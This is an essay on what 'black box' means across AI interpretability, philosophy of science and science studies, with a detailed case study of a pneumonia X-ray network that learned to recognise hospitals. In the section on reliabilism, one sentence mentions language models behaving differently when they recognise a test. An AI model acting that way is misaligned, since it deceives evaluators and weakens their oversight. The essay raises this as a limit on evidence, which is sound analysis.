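Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba, its main character, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is Simba. In three small models, this made the model prefer the halfway answer to the right one on 28 of 32 questions. Overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.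 A few neurons were often enough, and on 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common each switched the answer. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model had been less sure of the right answer, but on only 4 of the 13 where it had been more sure.

Separate groups of neurons with the same effect do not have to be rival explanations. In Yavuz's experiment the neurons' effects roughly added up, like votes. If a motion needs four votes in a committee of twelve, the first four members can pass it and so can the next four, but the explanation is the same in both cases, that the motion got four votes. Yavuz's result does undermine the habit of presenting one group of neurons as *the* mechanism.

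Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, came to a similar view of whole circuits, concluding that a search for circuits picks out one of many interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. They gave five models a copying task, in which a model reads A B C D, later reads A B C again, and has to continue with D. They ran the same search several times on common words and on rare ones, which gave 75 circuits. Connections found with one set of words also worked for the others, even though the circuits looked different enough to suggest that the models handled rare words differently. In all but the smallest model, a shared core reproduced at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks that did use two separate rules, and the tests found it.

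In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) kept the model and task the same and varied the analyst's choices. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An analyst has to decide how to disable parts of the network, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

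Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. The commonest statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many parts, mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few parts, mainly in the late layers. Seven others made up the rest. The chance that two analysts with randomly chosen settings would file different statements is

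1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + …) ≈ 0.73

where each squared term is the chance that both would file that particular statement. Mahale proposes that evidence of this kind is fit to file only if the commonest statement accounts for nearly all the analyses, or 80% at the very least.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because a summary with 10 connections and one with 5,000 could both be accurate and still emphasise different layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they emphasised, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed in 38% of pairs, so the search does better than chance, though an auditor would want closer agreement.

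The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues varied the words but kept one method, which may keep finding versions of the same mechanism. Mahale varied the method, also compared what the circuits did, and found almost no agreement beyond chance. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the circuits are all versions of one mechanism, but it could also mean that some of the published settings produce poor circuits. One old model and one task are not enough to tell.

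Researchers can resolve some disagreements with better experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes ordinary errors, such as having too little data or measuring the wrong thing, from cases in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. (The title refers to a well-known demonstration in which a brain scanner seemed to find activity in a dead fish because the researchers had deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.) Yavuz gives an example of measuring the wrong thing. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by which a model favored the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model needed the neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

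Williams and colleagues question whether a network must have a single right way to be divided up. Biologists study whole animals, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the true one. Similarly, a larger sparse autoencoder often splits one feature into several finer ones, which is a problem only if one expects a single true list of features. Williams and colleagues would judge a description by how well it helps people understand causes, predict what a model will do and change the model.

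This answer works when the descriptions can all be true together, as descriptions of a cell and of its molecules can. It doesn't help an auditor who has one report pointing to the early layers and another to the late ones. Méloux and colleagues similarly thought that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, but that people who want to understand it have a problem if several incompatible explanations fit.

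### Whether seeing is understanding

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) describe a chain of reasoning behind many demands for transparency. People assume that observing a system gives them insight, that insight becomes knowledge, and that knowledge lets them hold the system to account.

They trace this hope back to the eighteenth century. A Swedish law of 1766 gave publishers a right to see government records, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". But New York's "lantern laws" of the same century used visibility to control people, requiring Black, mixed-race and Indigenous slaves who went out after dark without a white person to carry a lamp. The effects of visibility therefore depend on who is looking at whom, and on what they can do about what they see.

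People can see inside a system without understanding it, because the information is illegible or because they lack the time or training to use it. Even if they understand it, they may lack the power to act on what they know. Ananny and Crawford cite a distinction between "soft" accountability, which obliges an organisation to answer for what it did, and "hard" accountability, which can punish it or make it pay compensation. A rejected loan applicant who fully understands the bank's rule still needs someone who can overturn the decision.

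Interpretability researchers would agree that being able to see inside a model is not the same as understanding it. They have always had access to models' weights, and their field exists because that access was not enough. But they can start to mistake seeing for understanding again once they have made something readable, as happened with saliency maps.

It is safer to test understanding by what a person can do with an explanation. For example, someone who has studied the network that adds on a circle can show that she understands it by working out which wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one if the network used only a single value of k. Recognising the diagram is not enough to show this.

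Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people, institutions and machines that make it up, instead of only inside it. Latour also looks outside the case when he returns to the disputes behind a settled fact. Both approaches find things that the weights do not contain, but seeing these things is not the same as understanding them. An ethnographer with 500 pages of interview notes still has to make sense of them.

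### Different explanations for different people

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity, which leaves open what makes an element of a system relevant. Zednik argues that a person must be able to cite a relevant element to explain the system's output or another of its elements, and that different people need different elements.

Zednik sorts the questions people ask about a black-box system into four kinds, adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr's account of how to explain vision. A program that rates loan applicants would raise all four kinds.

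| Question | Who is likely to ask | What an answer might mention |
|---|---|---|
| What does the program do? | A bank clerk who enters the data | It takes income, date of birth and address, and returns a risk score |
| Why does it give this answer? | A refused applicant or a regulator | Past customers with similar incomes often repaid late |
| How does it get from input to answer? | The engineer who maintains it | The steps that turn income and address into a score |
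| Where in the program does this happen? | An engineer who wants to change one step | The units and weights that carry it out |

A list of weights would be a bad explanation for the clerk, even if every number were correct. Zednik's scheme also applies Krishnan's advice to name the aim instead of asking for interpretability in general.

But people do not always ask the question that goes with their role. Rodríguez, for example, was the subject of a decision but wanted to know how the score was calculated. An explanation can also suit its audience and still mislead it, as the Shapley values for the two lending models could mislead an applicant who was thinking of selling her home. An adequate explanation has to answer the person's question and describe the model accurately.

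### Theories that only have to fit the record

Another proposal does not require an explanation to describe the model's real reasoning. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued for constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory has to agree with everything people can observe, but that scientists can accept and use it without believing its claims about things they cannot observe. A physicist can rely on the theory of electrons without deciding whether electrons exist.

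*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes explaining an AI model with a "theory", a set of readable rules that must match the model's answers in every case on record. Its example is a program that predicts from an abalone's shell and weight whether this edible sea snail is old enough to harvest. Suppose the rule "ready if the shell is longer than 12 centimetres" fits the first 50 animals, but the program answers "not ready" for the next one, which has a 13-centimetre shell and is unusually light. The keepers of the theory then have to revise the rule, perhaps by adding a minimum weight, and document how they did it. Farmers, buyers and inspectors all consult the same documented theory, so they should not get conflicting explanations of the program.

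Rudin's objection that surrogate models are sometimes wrong has less force here, because Müller and colleagues require an explanation to match the program's output on every past case. They don't guarantee a match on new cases, though, and the person who wants an explanation is often a new customer. They also make no claims about how the program works internally.

Agreement with the record is too easy a standard by itself, because a list of every past input and answer would meet it perfectly and explain nothing. Müller and colleagues therefore also want the rules to be compact and easy to understand, and the rules are explanatory mostly because they meet those requirements.

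It is also unclear where the observable part of a neural network ends. Anyone with the weights can read every activation, whereas electrons are too small to see. Müller and colleagues allow a theory to cover extra measurements from the model. If the record included all the activations, the rules would also have to match the intermediate steps, and the theory would become much more like mechanistic interpretability.

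Nobody can read the meaning of a model's activations directly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) addresses this problem by applying van Fraassen's view to sparse autoencoders. A researcher can use an autoencoder's features to predict and steer a model without claiming that they are the model's own concepts. This is sensible as long as the predictions are good, since researchers cannot yet verify the features. In several of the practical tests so far, however, simpler methods did at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

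### What makes one explanation better than another

When several explanations fit the evidence, people need some other reason to prefer one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect such reasons from four traditions in the philosophy of science and apply them to mechanistic interpretability. Bayesians ask how probable an explanation makes the evidence and how plausible the explanation was beforehand. Thomas Kuhn listed qualities that scientists value in a theory, such as accuracy, simplicity, breadth and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary. Followers of the fourth tradition, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call nomological, look for general laws.

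Deutsch's test is the least familiar and perhaps the most useful for circuits. His example is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in another goddess or another grief, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Changing the tilt in that explanation would change its predictions, one of which is that Australia has its summer during the European winter.

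In Yavuz's experiment, the explanation "these four neurons switched the answer" is easy to vary when four others would have switched it too. The explanation "the answer switches when the neurons' combined push is large enough" is harder to vary because it also predicts which subsets will fail to switch the answer.

A list of virtues does not include a rule for trading them off. An attribution graph becomes simpler and less accurate each time a researcher prunes it, and two careful researchers can stop at different points. Kuhn thought this was normal in science, and that scientists who shared the same values could still reasonably choose different theories. Auditors have less room for reasonable disagreement than scientists do, so someone would have to decide in advance how much each virtue counts.

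### Trusting a method without understanding it

In a 2021 paper on medical AI, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that doctors can often do without an explanation. On their view, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Doctors who prescribed aspirin before its mechanism was discovered in 1971 were justified in much the same way.

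Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, test this view on a hard case, because nobody can check a picture of a black hole by going there. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world so that they work roughly like a single dish the size of the Earth. The telescopes cover only a small part of that dish, so very different pictures are compatible with the same data. Imaging programs select among them using added assumptions, such as how smooth the picture should be. Before publishing the first image of a black hole in 2019, the collaboration had four teams work on it separately, and all four got a ring.

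Machine learning could speed up the imaging of black holes. The image published in 2019 used data from 2017, and one published in 2024 used data from 2018, so the backlog is growing. Doboszewski and Elder accept opaque machine-learning methods as long as other methods can check the results independently. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the opaque methods interpretable.

They worry about opacity in the physics. Astronomers interpret their pictures with simulations of hot gas swirling round a black hole. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, modellers do not fully understand why their simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. In 2022 none of the collaboration's simulations passed every test against the observations, and many flickered more than Sagittarius A* does. A network that learned from these simulations could reproduce their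 mistakes. Making the network easy to read would not correct them, because the faults would lie in its training data, as they did with the word "Posting".

Reliabilism justifies trust in a process that is right most of the time, but how often it is right depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. If 50 of the scans are of children and it gets only 30 of those right, it is 95% reliable overall but 60% reliable for children. A doctor who knows only the first number has less reason to trust its reading of a child's scan than she thinks. Someone can discover this without opening the program, but only by counting the children separately. A good test record is also weak evidence of how a language model will behave in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

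A program's record of correct answers, even a perfect one, is a reason to believe its answer but does not explain it. A patient who asks why the program diagnosed a tumour cannot find out from its success rate. Durán and Jongsma's view is therefore less a rival account of explanation than an argument that people often ask for an explanation when they need a reason to believe the answer.

### Choosing what to leave closed

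The philosopher Marco Nathan argued in his 2021 book *Black Boxes* that sciences explain partly by leaving some mechanisms undescribed. On his account, scientists first decide exactly what they want to explain. Then they identify the factors that make a difference to it and build a model in which those factors stand in for the undescribed mechanisms.

Gregor Mendel crossed peas with round seeds and peas with wrinkled ones, bred from the offspring, and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one of them at random, and that a seed is round if it gets at least one factor for roundness. Four combinations are equally likely, and three include a factor for roundness. Mendel did not know what the factors were made of. In 1990 biologists found that an extra piece of DNA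 in wrinkled peas disrupts a gene for making starch. The seeds end up with more sugar, take in more water, and shrivel as they dry. This explains why the peas wrinkle but adds nothing to Mendel's explanation of the ratio, which would be the same for any trait inherited the same way.

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, but he had no adequate account of how they do. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that if inheritance blends the parents' traits, as most people then assumed, a useful new trait would be halved each generation as its carriers bred with ordinary partners. After ten generations, about a thousandth of it would remain. Darwin's theory therefore depended on inheritance working some other way, which it does, because genes are passed on whole. Scientists can leave a mechanism as a black box when its details would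 not change the answer to their question, but sometimes they discover only later that the details would change it.

Interpretability researchers also choose which parts of a model to explain and which to leave unexplained. The graph that traced how Claude got from "Dallas" to "Austin" takes the attention patterns as given. That is reasonable for finding out whether the model represented Texas as an intermediate step. But the explanation of why it drew on "Dallas" instead of another word in the sentence is in the attention patterns.

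## Whether the different meanings hinder shared methods

Interpretability researchers and science-studies scholars leave different parts of an AI system unexamined, but they could still study one together. The phrase "black box" would hinder them if each group thought the other was examining the same parts. A program for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays is a good test case because its mistakes had causes in the network, in the hospitals and in how people had labelled the images.

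### A program that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new X-rays from those two sources and on X-rays from Indiana, which were not represented in the training data. The network is long out of date, but few cases are as well documented.

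The score is the chance that the network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on the mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Oddly, it also did worse on X-rays from each of its training hospitals separately, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. A program could therefore do well on the mixture by ignoring the lungs and rating every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. In the mixed test, about 92% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Given a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, the program correctly ranks the first higher whenever it comes from Mount Sinai and the second from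 the NIH, which happens in 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.74 of cases. In about another 0.25 of cases, both come from the same hospital and its ranking is right half the time, which adds 0.12. The total is 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues got when they tried this rule on their data.

To use this shortcut, the network would have to recognise the hospital from the picture. The researchers trained a second network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

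This showed that a network could use a patient's hospital to make predictions, but not that the pneumonia network did. So Zech and colleagues built new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, varying only how common pneumonia was at each.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | Score on the two training hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
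| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on, but its performance on the Indiana data did not improve. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 could partly be chance. The growing gap between the two columns is much harder to attribute to chance.

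### Four questions about one program

Someone could call this network a black box in any of the four senses, and each sense leads to a different investigation.

| Sense | Question | Method | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | Does the program work at a hospital it has not seen? | Test it there | It scores about as well as at home |
| Complexity | What in the picture does it use, and how? | Change the picture or the activations and watch the answer | A description that correctly predicts the effect of further changes |
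| Secrecy | Who has information about it that others lack? | Disclosure or an outside audit | Outsiders can check what the makers say |
| Settlement | How did people come to treat the labels as the truth? | Read the records and interview the people who made them | An account of the choices and objections that the evidence supports |

The input-output test found the problem without anyone looking inside the network, but it would miss some other shortcuts. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the patient's chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs might learn to look for the tube. It could then pass a test at a hospital where many patients had already been treated, but miss the collapse in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. To find this mistake, someone would have to either think of testing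 the network on untreated patients or examine what it uses to make its predictions.

Examining the network is not always enough either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes in 6,254 images. The researchers learned why only after they inspected images by hand and found out which equipment each department used. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards. An interpretability researcher could have found that the network responded to reversed colours, but would have needed someone who knew the hospital to explain how the reversal was related to pneumonia.

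Asking what has been treated as settled leads to the labels. The labels for the 42,396 Mount Sinai X-rays came from reports that radiologists had written during routine care, and nobody re-examined the images for the study. The researchers labelled 405 of the reports by hand and trained a simple program on them to label the rest. The program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the other two sources used. Many Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to travel to the X-ray department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The 34% pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai therefore reflects both how sick the patients were and how loosely the labels defined pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed.

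These answers complement each other. A network that ignored the tokens and colours and looked only at lungs would still learn Mount Sinai's broad definition, so the engineer needs to know the history of the labels. A sociologist who knows that history still cannot tell whether the network uses the tokens. Both would benefit from less secrecy, because the NIH's labels came from a proprietary program and the researchers did not know how many of the NIH's patients were inpatients rather than outpatients.

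An engineer can stop asking questions about a pneumonia program when it works at every hospital that will use it. A sociologist might become more interested at that point, because doctors would have less reason to question the program and its built-in definition of pneumonia.

### How the shared words can mislead

Suppose a hospital asks an interpretability researcher and a sociologist to open the black box of its X-ray program. The researcher asks for the weights, and the sociologist asks for the radiologists' reports and an interview with whoever wrote the labelling rules. Each could do the job well and report that the box is now open. A manager who reads only one of their reports might think the whole task is complete.

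A sociologist and an interpretability researcher may also disagree about when a program became a black box. For Latour, becoming one is partly a sign of success, because it happens when a machine works. For the researcher, the program was a black box from the day its training ended, whether or not it worked, and this is a defect. If doctors relied on the program for five years and gradually stopped checking its answers, the sociologist would say it was becoming a black box, and the researcher would see no change. Making a network easier to interpret can even create a black box in Latour's sense, as when researchers found readable features in a network and then trusted the tool that produced them without checking it.

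"Transparency" has the same problem. Paßmann and Boersma distinguish formalized transparency, knowing more about what is in the box, from practical transparency, being skilled enough with a tool to stop noticing it. They quote an example from Susan Leigh Star and two colleagues, in which a car is transparent to a driver who turns the key and drives off without knowing how the engine works. An engineer and a radiologist who both ask for a transparent X-ray program could therefore want nearly opposite things.

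The best evidence that a vague term can do damage comes from within interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- for research that finds the causal steps inside a network between its input and its output
- for any research that describes a network's inside
- for research by members of one particular community, whatever its method
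- for all interpretability research, especially on language models

Under the third meaning, a paper can count as mechanistic because of who wrote it. This came about as the term spread. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 for work on networks that classify images, to distinguish that work from saliency maps. Many of the researchers who took up the term moved on to language models, where others had been studying the insides of networks since about 2016 and had run a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The newcomers mostly shared their work on forums and chat servers. Many of them did not know the older research, and members of the older group often did not know that the newer one existed.

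Researchers duplicated each other's work. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. By 2018, researchers had also found that some tests for information hidden in a network seemed to extract more from random numbers than from numbers learned in training. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with the readability scores of sparse autoencoders.

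Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the common label now makes a divided field look united. But the division came first, from separate meeting places, funders and training. They note that researchers have usually sorted out other ambiguous words, such as "feature", by arguing about them in places they share. They write as members of the older community, and they support their history with papers and public complaints but don't measure how much work people repeated. Their account suggests that separation caused most of the harm and that a vague word made the separation harder to notice.

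### Why the harm may be small

Readers can usually tell from the context what a writer means by "black box". Few who come across the phrase in a report on a plane crash, for example, will think of a neural network. *Looking inside the black box*, the study of the German-language press, drew its 288 articles from 5,264 that used the phrase. Of the 43 uses it coded as being about AI, 40 were coded under no other subject, as were 45 of the 58 about transport.

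Across all subjects, the most common association by far was a lack of knowledge, which the coders recorded 159 times, compared with 12 for surveillance and 11 for incomprehensibility. In articles about AI, the most common association was the wish to trace how a system reaches its decisions, and 33 of the 43 uses were at least partly negative. So journalists mostly use the phrase to say that somebody does not know something, and the rest of the sentence specifies who and what. The four uses the study distinguished, from technical term to malicious concealment, differ mainly in those details.

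Some sentences combine different meanings of "black box". One article described data recorders, which became compulsory in new car models in Switzerland, as Big Brother riding along. The recorder is a black box in the everyday sense, and its owner may also not know who will use the data.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about researchers. The coders settled their decisions by discussion and did not test whether they would code the same passages alike when working separately. This matters most for similar categories, such as an event that nobody can understand and a decision that nobody can trace. More importantly, journalists wrote the articles, and their readers need only the gist. Researchers planning an experiment together need to agree on what they will measure, so a meaning that is clear enough for a newspaper may not be clear enough for them.

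Vagueness can also help people cooperate. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted evidence for a theory of evolution, its patron wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife, and the trappers who supplied many of the animals wanted to be paid. They did not need to agree on why the work mattered, because they shared what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to use for its own purposes but stable enough for all of them to recognise. One example was a map of California on which amateur collectors marked roads and campsites and the biologists marked ecological zones.

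The phrase "black box" might work as a boundary object by giving an engineer and a sociologist a reason to attend the same meeting. But the museum Star studied had more than a loosely shared idea. Its director also gave collectors strict instructions for recording where, when and in what surroundings they caught each animal, because specimens without those records would have been useless to him. Star later complained that people applied "boundary object" to anything open to several interpretations and forgot that the concept was about how groups organise their work. For the X-ray program, the equivalent of the museum's records would be a table listing the hospital, department, scanner and labelling rule for each image. Engineers and sociologists could both use it, whatever they meant by "black box".

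Other obstacles to joint work look larger than vocabulary. A writer can specify which sense is meant in one sentence, but learning to run a patching experiment or do fieldwork in a hospital takes months or years. Patients' records are confidential, and companies restrict access to their models. Money also matters. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability, and think this is one reason researchers in the older community adopted the name. Science studies offers young computer scientists no comparable financial incentive.

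The mixture of meanings seems to be a real but minor hindrance, which does most damage when people agree on a project and when they announce that it is finished. The evidence is indirect, because the press study looked at newspapers and the history of "mechanistic" is about two groups with similar technical skills. A better test would follow several mixed teams and record how often misunderstandings about the word delayed them, compared with missing permissions or missing skills.

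### Attempts to combine the approaches

In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), the computer scientists Ehsan and Riedl argue that explanation should include the people around a program. They began by asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. It invented the authors' names and added a third part to a two-part framework, a mistake that one of the real authors nearly missed. Ehsan and Riedl could not see ChatGPT's weights, and they doubted that a student who wanted help with homework could use an explanation of what activates neuron 2142.

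They suggest three alternatives to opening the box. The first is to record what people have done with a program's advice. In their example, a salesman called Aziz follows a pricing program's recommendation, which includes a list of the factors behind it, and loses the client. He might have decided differently if he had seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the program's prices, or that a director had recently sold the same product at a loss because of the pandemic. The second is to work from inputs and outputs, for example by breaking a question to a chatbot into easier ones whose answers the user can check. The third is to show people where designers' assumptions may fail, as a map of weak Wi-Fi spots in a home shows its owner where not to sit.

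These ideas could help with the X-ray program. A note saying that its makers had trained it at one hospital where a third of the X-rays counted as pneumonia, and at another where 1% did, would have warned doctors in Indiana. Writing that note would require both the engineers' test results and the history of the labels. Colleagues' reactions would have been less useful, because doctors at Mount Sinai might well have found the program helpful, and their approval would have made new users trust it more.

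Ehsan and Riedl judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what a person can do with it, such as contest a decision or learn when not to rely on the program. Engineers and sociologists could both apply this standard without first agreeing on what a black box is. It is less suitable for people who want to understand something they cannot change, such as a historian or a physicist. Ehsan and Riedl also go too far when they say that people who managed to open a large language model "will not understand what we see". Five months later, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude got from Dallas to Austin. Their argument about usefulness is stronger, since a student doing homework still could not use that result.

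Lawyers face a similar choice between examining the inside of a system and examining its surroundings. The European Union and others want social media companies to disclose how their algorithms work. Leerssen (2024) notes in *Outside the Black Box* that science studies scholars have recently questioned whether such disclosure is feasible or even meaningful, because a platform's behavior depends on circumstances outside its code.

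Teaching may do more for shared methods than a better definition would, because it addresses the lack of skills. In spring 2020 an American engineering course called Science, Technology and Society gave students a single list of concepts from both sides, including interpretive flexibility, the social construction of knowledge, chaos and probability distributions. In one exercise, the class derived an equation for human welfare over time and worked out how to share resources between generations to maximise it. The students then looked for the values in the "first principles" they had started from. They found an ideal of fiscal responsibility, and noticed that the equation left out inequality between people alive at the same time.

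This exercise applies both kinds of opening to the same object. Students needed the mathematics to find where the assumptions entered, but mathematics alone would have given them no reason to look. A course is easier to arrange than a research project because its teachers can choose a problem that suits both approaches. But it needs teachers from different fields who are willing to learn from each other, and departments at many universities make that awkward.

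### Changing the words

The easiest remedy is for people to say which sense they mean. "The program is a black box" could become "we do not know which parts of the picture the network uses" or "the NIH has not published its labelling program". Both replacements could be shown to be false, and they make it clearer what to do next. But defining a term does not keep its meaning from changing. Olah's colleagues explicitly defined mechanistic interpretability in 2021 as reverse-engineering a network's computations, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found that its meaning drifted anyway. Stating the sense is therefore more useful within one project or paper than as a rule for a whole field.

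Another suggestion is to add boxes of other colours. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, recall that the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson described scientific theories as passing from a black box, through a grey box in which some structure is visible, to a glass box. This is a reasonable way to say that understanding comes in degrees. But it leaves out the settlement sense, because people can stop asking questions about a machine whose every part is visible, as most cyclists have with bicycles. It also doesn't separate secrecy from complexity. Security researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has the model's weights, whether or not anyone understands them.

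Some scholars would rather give up the black-box image, or at least rely on it less. The media researcher Taina Bucher kept it to think about what people can know of algorithms, but in 2016 called it "somewhat of a distraction" from more pressing questions. The 2018 version of *Neither Black nor Box* adds that algorithms matter only in particular settings. That warning is useful in the X-ray case, where the choice of scanners and the wording of reports mattered as much as anything in the network.

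Longo (2025) goes further in *How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?* and proposes treating algorithms as something that unfolds in people's experience over time. A user may begin with a vague feeling that a platform is reacting to her and end with a theory of how it does so. This approach resembles Longo and Kudina's objection to looking for politics inside code, and it suits social media, where the feed and the user keep changing each other. It would have worked poorly for the pneumonia network. Doctors at Mount Sinai could have used the network every day without noticing the problem, because its answers would usually have been sensible. The problem appeared only when researchers tested the network on data from Indiana.

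*Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), a post on the blog Making Science Public, lists "black box" among the early metaphors for AI that hinted at risks without specifying them, but questions whether people can simply choose better ones. A new metaphor would gain new meanings as different groups adopted it, much as "mechanistic" did.

One objection to the black-box image applies whichever meaning is intended. In an essay for The Hedgehog Review, the artist and researcher Kevin Hamilton argues that a black box invites people to imagine themselves outside the system. A Facebook user who learns that an algorithm chooses her posts starts adjusting her settings to escape or control it, and the company then designs around her adjustments. Similarly, all four senses make it easy to picture the X-ray program as a sealed device on a radiologist's desk. But its labels came from radiologists'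 own reports, so a doctor who wrote "possible pneumonia" as a precaution was also helping to decide what the program would count as the disease.
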